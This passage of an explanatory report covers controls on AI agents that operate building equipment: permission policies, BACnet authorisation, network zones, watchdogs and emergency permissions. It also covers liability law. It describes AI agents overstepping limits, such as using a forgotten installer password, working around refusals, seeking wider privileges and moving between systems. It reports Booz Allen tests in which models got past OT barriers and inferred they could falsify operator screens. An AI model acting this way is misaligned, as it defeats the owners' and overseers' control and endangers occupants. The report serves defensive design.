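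The AgentDojo results, 1.0% for Progent and 0% for SEAgent, are not directly comparable because the two teams set up their agents differently and Progent's user approved everything. The choice for a building depends more on which rules each system can express. Progent's rules can compare numbers, so "at most 24 degrees" is easy to write. SEAgent's rules can match text patterns in a command but have no "less than" operator. Each Progent condition applies to a single command, so limiting how fast a value changes would require an extra component that remembers earlier values.

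*DRIFT* (2025) also has a model prepare constraints for each task, instructing it to list the shortest series of tool calls that would complete the task and the conditions each value must meet. Shi and colleagues object that DRIFT relies on a language model for its policies without a check like their solver's, so a model misled by planted text could widen the agent's permissions unnoticed.

In *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that "allow" and "deny" are too rigid, and propose replacing fixed rules with a separate reasoning component that considers who is asking, why and in what situation. In their example, a senior manager gets a detailed summary of a financial report, while a junior analyst making the same request gets one without client names and sensitive figures. They report no test results. The approach could work well for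 controlling what the energy agent reads, for instance by giving it the number of people on a floor but not their names. For commands to equipment, an owner would probably prefer a rule that gives the same answer every time.

### Who writes the policy?

Christodorescu and colleagues consider writing policies an unsolved problem. Software can perfectly enforce a bad policy, and the person who gives the agent its task may know nothing about security. They suggest an assistant that asks the user about gaps in a request. For the event on floor 9, it could ask when the guests leave and whether the cooling plant may run late.

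A language model that writes the whole policy can misunderstand the task. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request may produce a policy with too many permissions, and "save energy this week" is vague. Most of Progent's failures on Agent Security Bench involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. This is a concern for buildings, where point names are often inconsistent. A model might take the smoke-extract fan "EF-6" for an ordinary exhaust fan and include it in the ventilation policy.

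The model that writes the policy may also make the same mistakes as the agent. In Progent's main tests, GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policy. If GPT-4o misidentifies "EF-6" as an ordinary fan, the agent will try to slow the fan and the policy will permit this. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that an automated checker use a different model or different instructions from the planner, to make shared mistakes less likely.

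It would be safer to divide the work. The owner and a fire engineer write the building's policy, which bars every agent from smoke-control fans and doors. The building's engineer writes the list of 60 points with their limits. A model may then narrow that list for a task but never add to it. The worst policy the model can write therefore gives the agent all 60 points within their limits, instead of all 2,000.

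An owner can write the building's rules in Progent as generic policies, which stay fixed during a task and which the task's policy cannot override. If a generic policy explicitly allows a call, Progent does not consult the narrower policy for the task. An owner who writes "agents may adjust dampers" as a generic rule would therefore allow agents to adjust every damper in every task. To get A = U ∩ T ∩ B, the owner should write the building's rules as prohibitions and grant permissions only in the task's policy.

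A policy can also be too narrow. The agent then fails at ordinary jobs, and eventually someone in a hurry gives it back the old operator account. The engineer can avoid some of this by first running the policy for a month in a mode that only records what it would block. The agent keeps its wide access during that month, so the engineer should block its access to dangerous points from the start. A month without emergencies also won't show what access the agent needs during one, such as a burst pipe.

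### When the agent lacks a permission

When an agent needs a permission it does not have, the simplest response is to refuse. The agent's next step depends partly on the message it gets back. Progent's standard message explains the refusal and adds "Please try other tools or arguments", which helps an office agent finish its task but could encourage an energy agent to work around the refusal. Progent can instead stop the agent or notify the user, and either would be better for equipment that affects the air people breathe.

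An agent may also seek wider access after an ordinary fault, such as a damper motor that does not respond for a minute. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies agents that choose more powerful tools than a task requires. Its instructions tell an agent to prefer the least powerful tool and to try again at the same level before moving up. It also proposes a training method that rewards agents for treating wider access as a last resort. Better habits would mean fewer refused requests, but the access rules must still hold if those habits fail, as PocketOS's written rules failed.

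The system can also request the missing permission from a person. SEAgent lets the user refuse, allow the action once or always allow it. Choosing "always allow" creates a permanent exception that takes priority over other rules. Somebody woken by the request could easily choose it to avoid a second call, so a building should offer only "refuse" and "once" at night and leave permanent changes for working hours.

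People can set up permissions in advance for emergencies they can foresee. Such a permission stays inactive until certain conditions hold, then works for a short time and leaves a record. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a related idea, the "prescript", which is a rule that someone must follow before getting access. It discourages abuse by creating an opportunity for human judgement. With an emergency permission, people exercise most of this judgement beforehand, when they choose the conditions.

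### A water leak at night

At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, a sensor in a floor 7 kitchen detects water. The energy agent can read the sensor, but its working hours ended on Friday evening and none of its 60 points is a water valve.

If the BMS rejects the agent's request to close the valve, the alarm still goes to the duty engineer, as it did before the building had an agent. She lives 40 minutes away, and in that time the water may reach the offices below. If the agent can ask her, she can approve the closure from home within a minute or two, but the valve stays open if she doesn't wake up and answer.

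An emergency permission could close the valve without her. The manager, the engineer and a plumber would agree on its terms beforehand:

- It covers the valve for the kitchens' and toilets' water on floor 7, and the agent may close it but not open it.
- It becomes active only if the floor sensor detects water and the meter on the same pipe shows an unusual flow. The agent can write neither value.
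- It does not become active during a fire alarm.
- It expires after 30 minutes.
- The BMS records every step and immediately notifies the duty engineer and the guard.

Under the second condition, a planted sentence about a flood in a repair request does not unlock anything. The fire alarm condition is needed because a sprinkler also puts water on the floor, and an agent should not interfere with the water supply during a fire. The sprinkler valve should always be off limits to the agent, so it belongs among the building's prohibitions, which no emergency permission can override.

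With terms this exact, the building may not need an agent for this job. An ordinary controller could compare the two readings and close the valve, and it would be easier to test. An agent makes more sense if the decision takes some interpretation, for example if four pipes run behind the kitchen and the flow readings point to more than one. The permission would then name the four valves and let the agent close one. A wrong choice would leave the leak running and another part of the building without water, but the engineer could undo it when she arrived.

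The permission expires at half past two, but the valve stays closed. Somebody has to repair the pipe and turn the water back on before the staff arrive on Monday. The manager should read the record that morning. If the sensor was faulty, the conditions need to change. If the agent has used the permission three times in a month, the building has a plumbing problem that changing its permissions won't fix.

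## What stops an agent from moving from one building system to another?

In a building with older controls, often very little stops an agent from moving between systems. Fans, lights and doors may share one network, and much of the equipment on it carries out any correctly formatted command it receives. Owners can add barriers, such as a divided network or a switch on a fan's own control panel. The main evidence on how well such barriers work against AI agents comes from a factory laboratory, where they slowed the agents down, but the agents still achieved all eight of their objectives.

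### How access spreads

Suppose the engineer in the invented 12-storey office has cut the energy agent's account on the building management system (BMS) to 60 ventilation points. This limits what the agent can do through the BMS. But if the agent's computer is on the same network as the fan and lighting controllers, the agent could send a command straight to a controller without the BMS checking it.

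A gateway, a computer that passes messages between two systems, can extend the agent's access. To work quickly, a gateway may stay logged in to all its devices. An agent that gains control of the gateway can then command those devices without knowing their passwords.

An agent can also move between systems through a remote maintenance account. The company that services the cooling plant may log in from its own office with an account that reaches the whole control network, because that was quicker to set up than access to only the cooling machines. If the energy agent finds the password in an old document, it gains the same access.

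The damage then depends on how the equipment responds to a command from an unexpected sender. In many buildings, that response depends on BACnet.

### What BACnet checks

BACnet (Building Automation and Control Network) is the common protocol for building equipment. It lets a fan controller from one manufacturer exchange readings and commands with a BMS from another. An addendum from the American engineering society that publishes the standard describes BACnet as fundamentally a protocol for the free interchange of information (ASHRAE, 2024).

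The original form has no reliable way to verify who sent a message. Each device has a number, but nothing proves that a device is using its own. On an unsecured network, someone could plug in an unknown device and send messages to any connected network. Owners who wanted to verify senders had to rely on manufacturers' own solutions, such as a list of permitted senders in each device.

BACnet Secure Connect, the encrypted version of BACnet, requires every device to have a certificate, a digital document that proves it may join the network, so a visitor's laptop without one cannot send commands. But every device that has joined has the same authority, as ASHRAE points out. If the energy agent's computer has a certificate, it can write to the lights on floor 9 as easily as to the fans. A device that an attacker has taken over can still claim another device's number.

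ASHRAE addressed this in November 2024 with rules for authentication, which proves which device is sending, and authorisation, which settles what that device may do. ASHRAE SSPC 135's *Addendum 135-2020cp Now Published* (2024) announces them as revision 29 of the protocol. Most sensor readings stay open to everyone. Before a device carries out a protected operation, such as a control command, it checks the sender's identity and looks for a policy that allows the operation. The policy names the sender, the target devices and the period, and sets how the sender must prove its identity. It also lists the kinds of operation allowed. These are the kinds that matter most for the energy agent:

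| Permission in the standard | What it allows | Should the energy agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust | Changing target values, such as a room's airflow | Yes, on ventilation controllers |
| Control | Writing values that run equipment, such as a fan's speed | Yes, on ventilation controllers |
| Override | Taking a point out of service, or issuing commands that limit ordinary control | No |
| Config | Changing a controller's settings and programs | No |
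| Bind | Setting up a device to read or write elsewhere with its own credentials | No |
| Auth | Changing the authorisation settings | No |

The "bind" permission could create a confused deputy, though its name sounds harmless. An agent with this permission could set up a fan controller to write to a device that the agent itself is not allowed to access.

The current standard can only partly restrict who may write to a given point, because its predefined permissions apply to kinds of operation rather than to individual points. If one controller runs both the fan and the smoke damper on floor 6, an agent with "control" permission on that controller could presumably write to both. A manufacturer may define extra permissions for its own device, possibly including one for a single point, but the owner then depends on what each manufacturer offers. Putting smoke control on a separate controller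 is safer.

Also, the policy applies to a device, not to the person or program using it. If the agent sends its commands through the BMS server, the fan controller receives the server's device number and applies the server's permissions, which are probably broad. To limit the agent, either the BMS has to enforce the limits itself or the agent needs its own device number and certificate.

An administrator can store the policy in each target device or have a central server issue it as a signed token. Unlike the token at PocketOS, this token works only for the device it names, so a copy left in a file would be useless to any other device. ASHRAE recommends tokens for temporary access, such as a technician's visit, and they would suit the contractor who services the cooling plant.

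When a device refuses an operation, it can return an error naming the missing permission. This helps a technician, but an agent that keeps looking for a way around the refusal would also learn which permission it needs.

Few owners can assume they have any of this. BACnet Testing Laboratories, which runs the certification programme for BACnet products, reminded manufacturers in December 2025 that it still accepts products built to revision 18, eleven revisions before BACnet added authorisation. An older network hub may also strip the sender's proof of identity from a message before passing it on, so an owner who buys new controllers may have to replace the hubs as well.

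### Barriers between the agent and the equipment

Because BACnet leaves these gaps, an owner needs other barriers. The table lists them roughly in the order in which a command meets them.

| Barrier | What it stops the cleaning robot from doing | What it stops the energy agent from doing |
|---|---|---|
| Network zones | Sending a command to the basement door | Reaching the door controllers, even with a valid password |
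| Gateway with a list of commands | Requesting floor 8 | Writing to any point except its 60 |
| Range check in the local controller | Sending the lift to a floor that is closed to all robots | Slowing a fan below its minimum speed |
| Manual local-control switch | Using a lift that staff have taken back | Starting a fan that a technician has switched off |
| Interlock | Moving the lift with its doors open | Running a duct heater without airflow |
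| Independent watchdog | Holding the lift for an hour | Leaving a crowded floor short of fresh air |

#### Zones and gateways

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. An owner following the standards groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and allows traffic between them only through controlled connections called conduits. The invented office might have one zone for ventilation, another for doors and alarms, a third for lifts, and one for each agent. The robot's zone would have a conduit to the lifts but none to the doors. The basement door would still open for any command it received, but the robot's command could no longer reach it.

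Zones do not stop the robot's trip to floor 8, because the robot has to send lift requests across the conduit to do its job. A simple firewall that checks only a message's source and destination would also let this request through. A gateway that inspects the contents of messages can block it. The engineer gives the gateway a list of permitted requests, such as "this robot, floors 3 to 5, cleaning hours", and it discards everything else. ASHRAE mentions "firewall routers" that inspect BACnet messages in a similar way. For the energy agent, the list would contain the 60 points and their permitted values, so the owner would have a limit on each point even if the controllers use the original BACnet.

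The gateway then becomes the most valuable computer on the network because it connects to both sides. Neither agent should have an account on it or be able to edit the list. The separation between zones also tends to weaken over time. A contractor might add a cable or a wireless link to finish a job, and the network diagram would still show two separate networks. The engineer should therefore try to reach a door controller from the energy agent's computer occasionally, and certainly after building work.

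#### Controllers, switches and interlocks

If a bad command gets through the gateway, the local controller can still reject it. A fan controller that accepts only speeds from 40% to 100% will reject a command for 10% from any source. The lift in the Tampines library is protected in the same way by its list of floors. These limits work only if the agent cannot change them, which is one reason to deny it the "config" permission.

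A manual switch can take equipment out of software control entirely. Many fan motors have one on their panel, marked "hand", "off" and "auto", and the motor responds to the BMS only in "auto". A technician can turn the switch to "off" before working on the fan, but she should also isolate the power and lock it off, because a control switch isn't meant to keep her safe. The drawback is that people forget to return the switch to "auto", and a fan left in "hand" may run at full speed for months while the energy agent keeps sending commands that have no effect.

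Interlocks protect against physical danger. An electric heater in an air duct, for instance, usually has a switch that cuts its power when the air stops moving. If the energy agent stops the fan and leaves the heater on, the switch cuts the heater's power before it overheats. The agent cannot prevent this if the switch is wired directly into the heater's circuit. Some products do this in software instead, and an agent that can reprogram the controller could remove that protection.

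#### Watchdogs

A watchdog is a timer or small device that monitors another system and takes over if something is wrong. The simplest kind checks for a regular signal from the energy agent and returns the fans to their ordinary schedule if the signal stops. This catches an agent that has crashed, but not one that is still running but doing the wrong thing.

The office therefore also needs a watchdog that measures results. It could have its own carbon dioxide sensor on each floor and take control of the fans from the agent if a reading stays too high for ten minutes. This would catch a mistake that passes every other check, such as setting all 12 floors to their minimum fan speed on the day of a conference. The sensors should not send their readings through the BMS, since a fault or an intruder there could affect both the fans and the readings. A timer on the lift could similarly end the robot's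 trip if the robot holds the doors open for more than two minutes.

### When the power or the permission service fails

An owner also has to decide what each system does when something it depends on fails, and the right choice for a door can be the opposite of the right choice for a fan.

Engineers call a lock "fail-secure" if it stays locked without power and "fail-safe" if it unlocks. A storeroom can have a fail-secure lock. A lock that could trap people on an escape route has to release when the power fails or the server that checks badges stops working, because a fire may destroy the power cable or the server. An electromagnetic lock suits escape routes because it holds only while current flows. Installers usually add a direct connection from the fire alarm and a button beside the door that cuts the current without relying on software.

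The requirement is that people can get out. Some locks have an inside handle that always opens the door mechanically, so the outside can stay locked during a power cut. Local building and fire codes determine which arrangement a door needs.

An agent may be able to unlock fail-safe doors indirectly, because they unlock when they lose power. Suppose the energy agent may switch off electrical circuits on empty floors, and one of those circuits also feeds the door locks. The agent could then unlock the doors without permission to control them, and the access control system might record only a loss of power. An agent could do the same through anything that can set off the fire alarm. The engineer should find out what each circuit feeds before adding it to the agent's list.

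The robot runs on a battery, so it keeps moving during a power cut. If the doors around it have unlocked, only its map keeps it out of the rooms behind them. It should park out of the way, as it would during a fire alarm.

If the agent, the BMS or the network fails, the safest response is usually to keep the ventilation running. Each floor's controller should store a basic schedule so that people still have fresh air. The controller should also discard the agent's last command then, as it should when the agent's working hours end.

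If the permission service fails, the energy agent should stop but the fans should keep running. With BACnet's tokens, the agent could keep working until its token expired, because a controller can verify a token's signature without contacting the server that issued it. A one-hour token therefore limits the agent to an hour of unsupervised work after a failure. The engineer can test this by unplugging the agent on an ordinary working day and the permission server on another day.

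### Booz Allen's laboratory tests

On 6 October 2026, the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published tests in which AI agents tried to get through barriers like these. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes the test site, an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that stood in for a manufacturing plant. The laboratory had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors, a robotic arm and the supervisory software that operators use to run a plant. According to Infocom, a Greek technology publication, the equipment came from several manufacturers, and the network had separate corporate, intermediate and production zones.

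Booz Allen used two unnamed advanced models from leading providers. The operators gave the models general directions and the network boundaries, but no engineering documents. The models had to stop for human approval before exploiting a weakness or doing anything with a physical effect.

The models achieved the objective in all eight scenarios. In one, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer boundary. In another, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights and moved it. The duty engineer in the invented office lives 40 minutes away, so she would arrive too late if an alert only called her to the building.

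Firewalls, network separation and security software on individual computers slowed the models, blocked some of their actions or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command. In one run, a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely, which supports having a manual switch on equipment that could hurt someone. But the models often changed their method or found another route, so a barrier that delayed them helped only if somebody noticed and responded.

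The finding most relevant to buildings is that one gateway in the supervisory system had live, logged-in sessions with 14 devices, including every programmable controller that the model had identified. Control of that gateway opened a path to all of them. A BMS server with open connections to the controllers on 12 floors would provide the same kind of path. The model also concluded that it could send commands to the controllers while making the operators' screens show false information. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, points out that the model inferred this ability, and that the tests did not show false measurements deceiving a real operator. Even so, the possibility is a good reason to give the watchdog its own sensors.

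The tests provide less evidence about human approval. The models paused when the rules required it, but the operators then approved the actions, so the results don't show what the models would have done after a refusal.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises the Chantilly laboratory alongside the firm's security services, and Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026) describes the firm's AI products for defending against AI attacks. The firm also chose the objectives and built the environment for the tests. According to Eurasia Review, others would have to repeat the tests to establish how widely the results apply. The published report describes its findings as preliminary.

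A factory also differs from an office building. The motor drive is the closest match because similar drives run large ventilation fans, but these accounts include no lifts or access-controlled doors. The laboratory's zones may have made it harder to cross than a building where everything shares one network. But a well-equipped building may have more hard-wired safeguards around its lifts and fire systems. Infocom reports that the consequences in a real plant would depend on its design, its mechanical safeguards and the attacker's access.

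The operators had also told the models to break in. An energy agent has no such instruction, so the tests don't measure how often it would try. They do give some idea of how much protection a barrier gives once an agent tries, either because a planted instruction has hijacked it or because something on the other side would help it reach a goal.

Booz Allen recommends stricter network separation, limits on remote access, and an end to default and reused passwords. It also advises owners to monitor changes to controllers, because the models were harder to detect when they used ordinary commands over trusted connections. For recovery, it recommends keeping tested backups of control programs and settings, and practicing restoring them. An office whose fan controllers have lost their programs would also need these backups, but the only copy may be on a laptop belonging to the company that installed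 the controllers.

The security company Frenos ran separate tests using supplied information and simulations instead of real equipment. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the three best commercial models produced workable plans against water and power systems in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. But models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. A plan can ignore barriers that exist in the real network, so these percentages probably overstate how often the plans would succeed.

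An attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, against Mexican government organisations, and the AI identified a water utility's management interface as a route towards the control systems. Help Net Security reports that the security company Dragos, which described the intrusion in May 2026, found no evidence that the attacker reached those systems. It is encouraging that the attack seems to have stopped short of the control systems, but this is weak evidence because it is a single case and a human was directing the attack.

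### Government guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, ten months before the Booz Allen tests, CISA in the US and ASD's ACSC in Australia advised against giving AI systems standing connections into control networks. Their *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published with partner agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is voluntary advice for owners of critical infrastructure. Many office buildings are not critical infrastructure, but most of the advice still applies to them because its definition of operational technology includes building management, fire control and physical access control systems.

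The agencies prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI system, and the AI system has no permanent connection into the network. An agent that only recommends changes fits this design easily. The energy agent has to change fan speeds, so it needs a way to send commands. It could leave its proposed settings on a computer outside the control network. Every ten minutes, a small program inside the network would collect them, check them against the 60 points and their ranges, and apply those that passed. The agent could not open a connection to any controller, and the program would accept only numbers, so planted text could not get through. The delay hardly matters for ventilation. This arrangement would not work for the robot, which needs a response from the lift while it waits, so its route has to stay open and depends more on the gateway's list for protection.

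CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, because a problem can grow before the operators notice. Where AI does control equipment, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring a person in. They are firmer about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies expect language models to be used mostly in business systems, on exported data, and simpler predictive models to be used closer to the machinery. The invented energy agent therefore goes beyond the uses they consider typical.

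Each AI system should also have its own identity in the logs, distinct from human users and ordinary machines. If the office's energy agent still uses an account made for a human operator, an investigator could not tell whose command closed a damper.

The agencies ask owners to ensure that every process that uses AI can return to ordinary automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for taking control away from the AI system. They advise buyers to negotiate the right to switch off AI features and to ask vendors whether a product works without a constant internet connection. A product that stops ventilating when its cloud service is down would be a poor choice.

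Manual control also requires people who know how to use it. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. The facilities manager could switch the energy agent off for a day every few months and have her staff run the ventilation themselves. They would keep their skills, and she would find out whether the schedules stored in the controllers still suit the building, since they may date from before the law firm moved in.

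## Who may grant permission, and who is responsible when an agent exceeds it?

The owner of a building's equipment usually decides which agents may use it, within the limits of the law and the leases. Tenants, contractors and software companies each hold a smaller share of the authority. Responsibility when an agent exceeds its permission is less settled. In August 2026 a US appeals court held that the user of a shopping agent, not the company that made it, had probably "accessed" a retailer's computers, but left most other claims open. In the EU, several new product rules take effect for building equipment in stages between September 2026 and August 2028.

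### What each party can authorise

In the invented 12-storey office, the landlord owns the lifts, the shared doors and the ventilation plant, and a law firm rents floor 9. Leases and local law vary, but authority would typically divide like this:

| Party | What it can authorise | What it cannot authorise |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Agents' use of lifts, shared doors and central plant | Anything that fire law forbids or that would break a lease |
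| Tenant | Agents on its own computers and in its own rooms | Use of shared equipment beyond what the lease allows |
| Facilities manager | Daily access, within limits the owner has set | Exceptions to the owner's rules |
| Equipment maker | Which commands its product accepts | Who may send those commands in a particular building |
| Integrator, the company that connects the systems | Only what the owner has asked it to set up | Extra access that makes its own work easier |
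| Agent's operator, the organisation that runs the agent | The agent's task and its use of credentials issued for that task | Access to other people's equipment |
| Model developer | How its customers may use the model | Any access to the building |

Nobody in the table can pass on more authority than they hold. The integrator has almost no authority of its own but often has the widest access. On installation day, its engineer may hold every password in the building. If she gives the energy agent an operator's account because that is the quickest way to finish the job, the agent gets permissions that the owner never agreed to.

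One company can hold several of these roles. A landlord may run its own agent, and a lift maker that sells a cloud connection for robots, as Otis does, helps manage access as well as making the lift. The contract should specify which role the company acts in when it approves a request.

### When a tenant and an owner disagree

Suppose the law firm expects a furniture delivery at 7 p.m. An administrator tells the firm's own agent to book the goods lift and open the shared loading door when the van arrives. The building owner's rules forbid tenants' agents from operating lifts or shared doors.

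The administrator has authority over the delivery and the agent, but her firm may use the lift only as its lease allows. If the lease subjects that use to the building rules, the ban probably stands. If the lease entitles the firm to use the lift at any hour, and the lift can be booked only through software, the firm has a better argument that the owner cannot exclude its agent. Even then, the firm should raise this with the owner rather than let the agent go ahead, because the door also protects tenants who have no part in the dispute. Until somebody with authority over the equipment decides, the narrower instruction should apply.

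The two requests also deserve different answers, because a mistaken booking is easy to cancel, whereas an open loading door can let a stranger in. The owner could let agents propose bookings for the front desk to confirm, and leave control of the door to the guard. The agent would still save the administrator some work.

A blanket ban could stop an employee who cannot press lift buttons from using an assistant on her phone to call the lift, and disability law may require the owner to allow it. Somebody should therefore be able to grant exceptions quickly. Conflict can also arise when a landlord wants to send a cleaning robot into a tenant's rooms. Owning the floor does not by itself entitle the landlord to do this, since a lease usually limits the landlord's own right to enter.

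The owner can enforce the ban only if the booking system recognises an agent. If the law firm's agent logs in as the administrator, the system's records will show an ordinary employee booking a lift.

### What "exceeding authorised access" means in US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law in the US, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. The Supreme Court ruled on what counts as exceeding authorisation in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work.

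The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database even though his reason for doing so was improper. Someone exceeds authorised access by entering a part of a computer that is off limits to them, such as a particular file or database. The court called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, but left open whether the limits must be technical or can also be set by a contract or policy.

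Overreach is much broader than unauthorized access. If the energy agent's account covers the lights and the agent switches them off without being asked, it has overreached, but its access was authorized. If it uses an installer's forgotten password to enter the door controllers, its access appears to be unauthorized. The basement door that obeys any command is harder to classify, because the owner never allowed the robot in but never built a barrier to keep it out either. An owner who wants to rely on this law should therefore have both a written rule and a technical check on the door.

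The CFAA's remaining conditions fit buildings poorly. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Cooley, lists what Amazon had to prove in its case against an AI company. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or in excess of it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. A robot that rides to floor 8 for water obtains hardly any information and costs the owner almost nothing. Other parts of the CFAA deal with damage to computers, but for many building cases a lease or a service contract would be more useful.

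### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The central issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity* is whether a user's consent is enough when the system's owner objects. The case concerns online shopping, so it is indirect evidence about buildings, but the user, Amazon and Perplexity are in much the same positions as the tenant, the landlord and the company that supplies the tenant's agent.

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. According to The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not permitted in the store. Perplexity chose not to include the signal that would have let Amazon detect and block the agent. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

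On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she found Amazon had not authorised the access, whatever permission the customer had given. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), according to Mondaq, the appeals court similarly held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords, and that continuing after a written demand to stop was unauthorised.

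The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, set Chesney's order aside on 4 August. It based its decision on who had accessed Amazon's computers, and did not rule that a customer's consent overrides Amazon's refusal. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's, so the court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with Perplexity's help. The court described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

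The court limited its ruling to hacking law and the facts before it, leaving open claims based on contract or other civil wrongs. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. A company that controls its agent more closely, or whose servers connect directly to the other party's, might also count as the one gaining access.

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's amended complaint of 21 September relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant Muse, with a message that unauthorised agents violate conditions its customers have accepted.

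The case is still going on. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). As of the latest report, on 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet finally decided whether a user's consent is enough.

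How the law firm's agent connects could make a legal difference. An agent that works through the administrator's browser resembles Perplexity's Assistant. If the vendor's servers send commands straight to the landlord's lift service, the vendor runs more risk, especially after the landlord has told it to stop. Either way, the landlord can still use the lease against the law firm. The lease probably gives the landlord its strongest position, because a tenant has negotiated and signed it, whereas few shoppers have read Amazon's conditions.

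Permission is harder to settle for visitors. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, warns that contractual barriers can create legal risk for people who didn't know they needed permission. A visitor whose phone assistant calls a lift hasn't signed a contract, so a technical limit on what the lift accepts is fairer to her than a rule on a website.

### Which party should be responsible for overreach?

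#### The organisation that deployed the agent

The case for holding the agent's operator responsible is that the operator chose the task, supplied the credentials and gained from the work. The operator is also easy to find. An office worker left without fresh air can identify the company that manages the ventilation, but she may never learn which model that company uses. Brinsa would assign responsibility to the people who gave the agent its power, and in a building most of them work for the operator or the owner.

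People often quote FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson in support of this view. The primary source is the recording of his interview at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, which Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* links to. Reuters' *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents* gives his main comparison, that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

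It is less clear whom Ferguson meant by "someone". Reuters took him to suggest that developers who instruct agents would be liable, while Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, summarises the warning as placing accountability on human operators. In several of this year's incidents, the developer was running its own agent in a test, so both descriptions fit the same company. In an office, the developer and the operator would usually be separate companies, and Ferguson's comparison does not settle how to divide the blame between them. His remarks are also not a legal ruling.

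The main objection is that an operator may have told the agent not to do what it did, as PocketOS had. A small tenant can read a vendor's instructions and choose sensible settings, but it cannot inspect the model. If the tenant bears the whole loss, the company best able to correct the model's behaviour has less reason to do so.

#### The developer whose model overstepped

The best argument for making the developer responsible is that it can change how a model reacts to a refusal and can see patterns across thousands of customers that the staff of any one building would miss. EU law is moving partly in this direction. The new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence, though the directive does not cover a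 company's purely financial losses.

But a developer doesn't know the details of a particular building, such as that "EF-6" is a smoke fan or that the owner has closed floor 4. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, argues that the user, not the maker, operates the tool. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that Ferguson himself once objected to penalising the maker of a general writing tool for the possibility that customers would misuse it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to extending liability to agents because they require a person to access a computer intentionally. A developer whose agent unexpectedly breaks into a system may not have intended that access.

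#### The owner who left an interface unchecked

When a door controller accepts commands without checking them, the door's owner can often prevent the harm most easily. One check on the controller would stop the cleaning robot, every other agent and any human intruder who sends the same command, and nobody else in the building can add it. The owner also has duties to the people inside, regardless of who sent the command.

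However, a weak lock does not give anyone permission to enter. It would be unfair to hold the owner responsible for an agent they never invited and may not have known about. Owners also cannot close every security gap, and some agents keep looking for one after they are refused access.

These arguments are strongest when each applies to a different part of the same accident. Suppose the energy agent finds an old installer's password in a maintenance folder and unlocks floor 9, and a thief takes one of the law firm's laptops. The operator gave the agent the folder without checking it, the model used a password nobody had issued to it, and the owner had left that password unchanged for years. The law firm should be able to claim from one party without first working out each party's share. The operator is the best candidate because it set the agent to work, and its contracts can let it recover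 part of the money from the others. This fails if the operator is a small company without insurance, so the owner should ask for proof of insurance before granting access.

Dividing the loss would require good records. Zweifel-Keegan infers from FTC chairman Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails that companies will need logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits were enforced. The FTC has not formally required such logs.

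### The rules in the EU and the US

No EU law deals specifically with AI agents in buildings. Three regulations cover parts of the subject, and their dates are easy to confuse:

| Rule | What it can cover in a building | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Connected products such as door readers and controllers | 11 September 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | New robots and other machines | 20 January 2027 |
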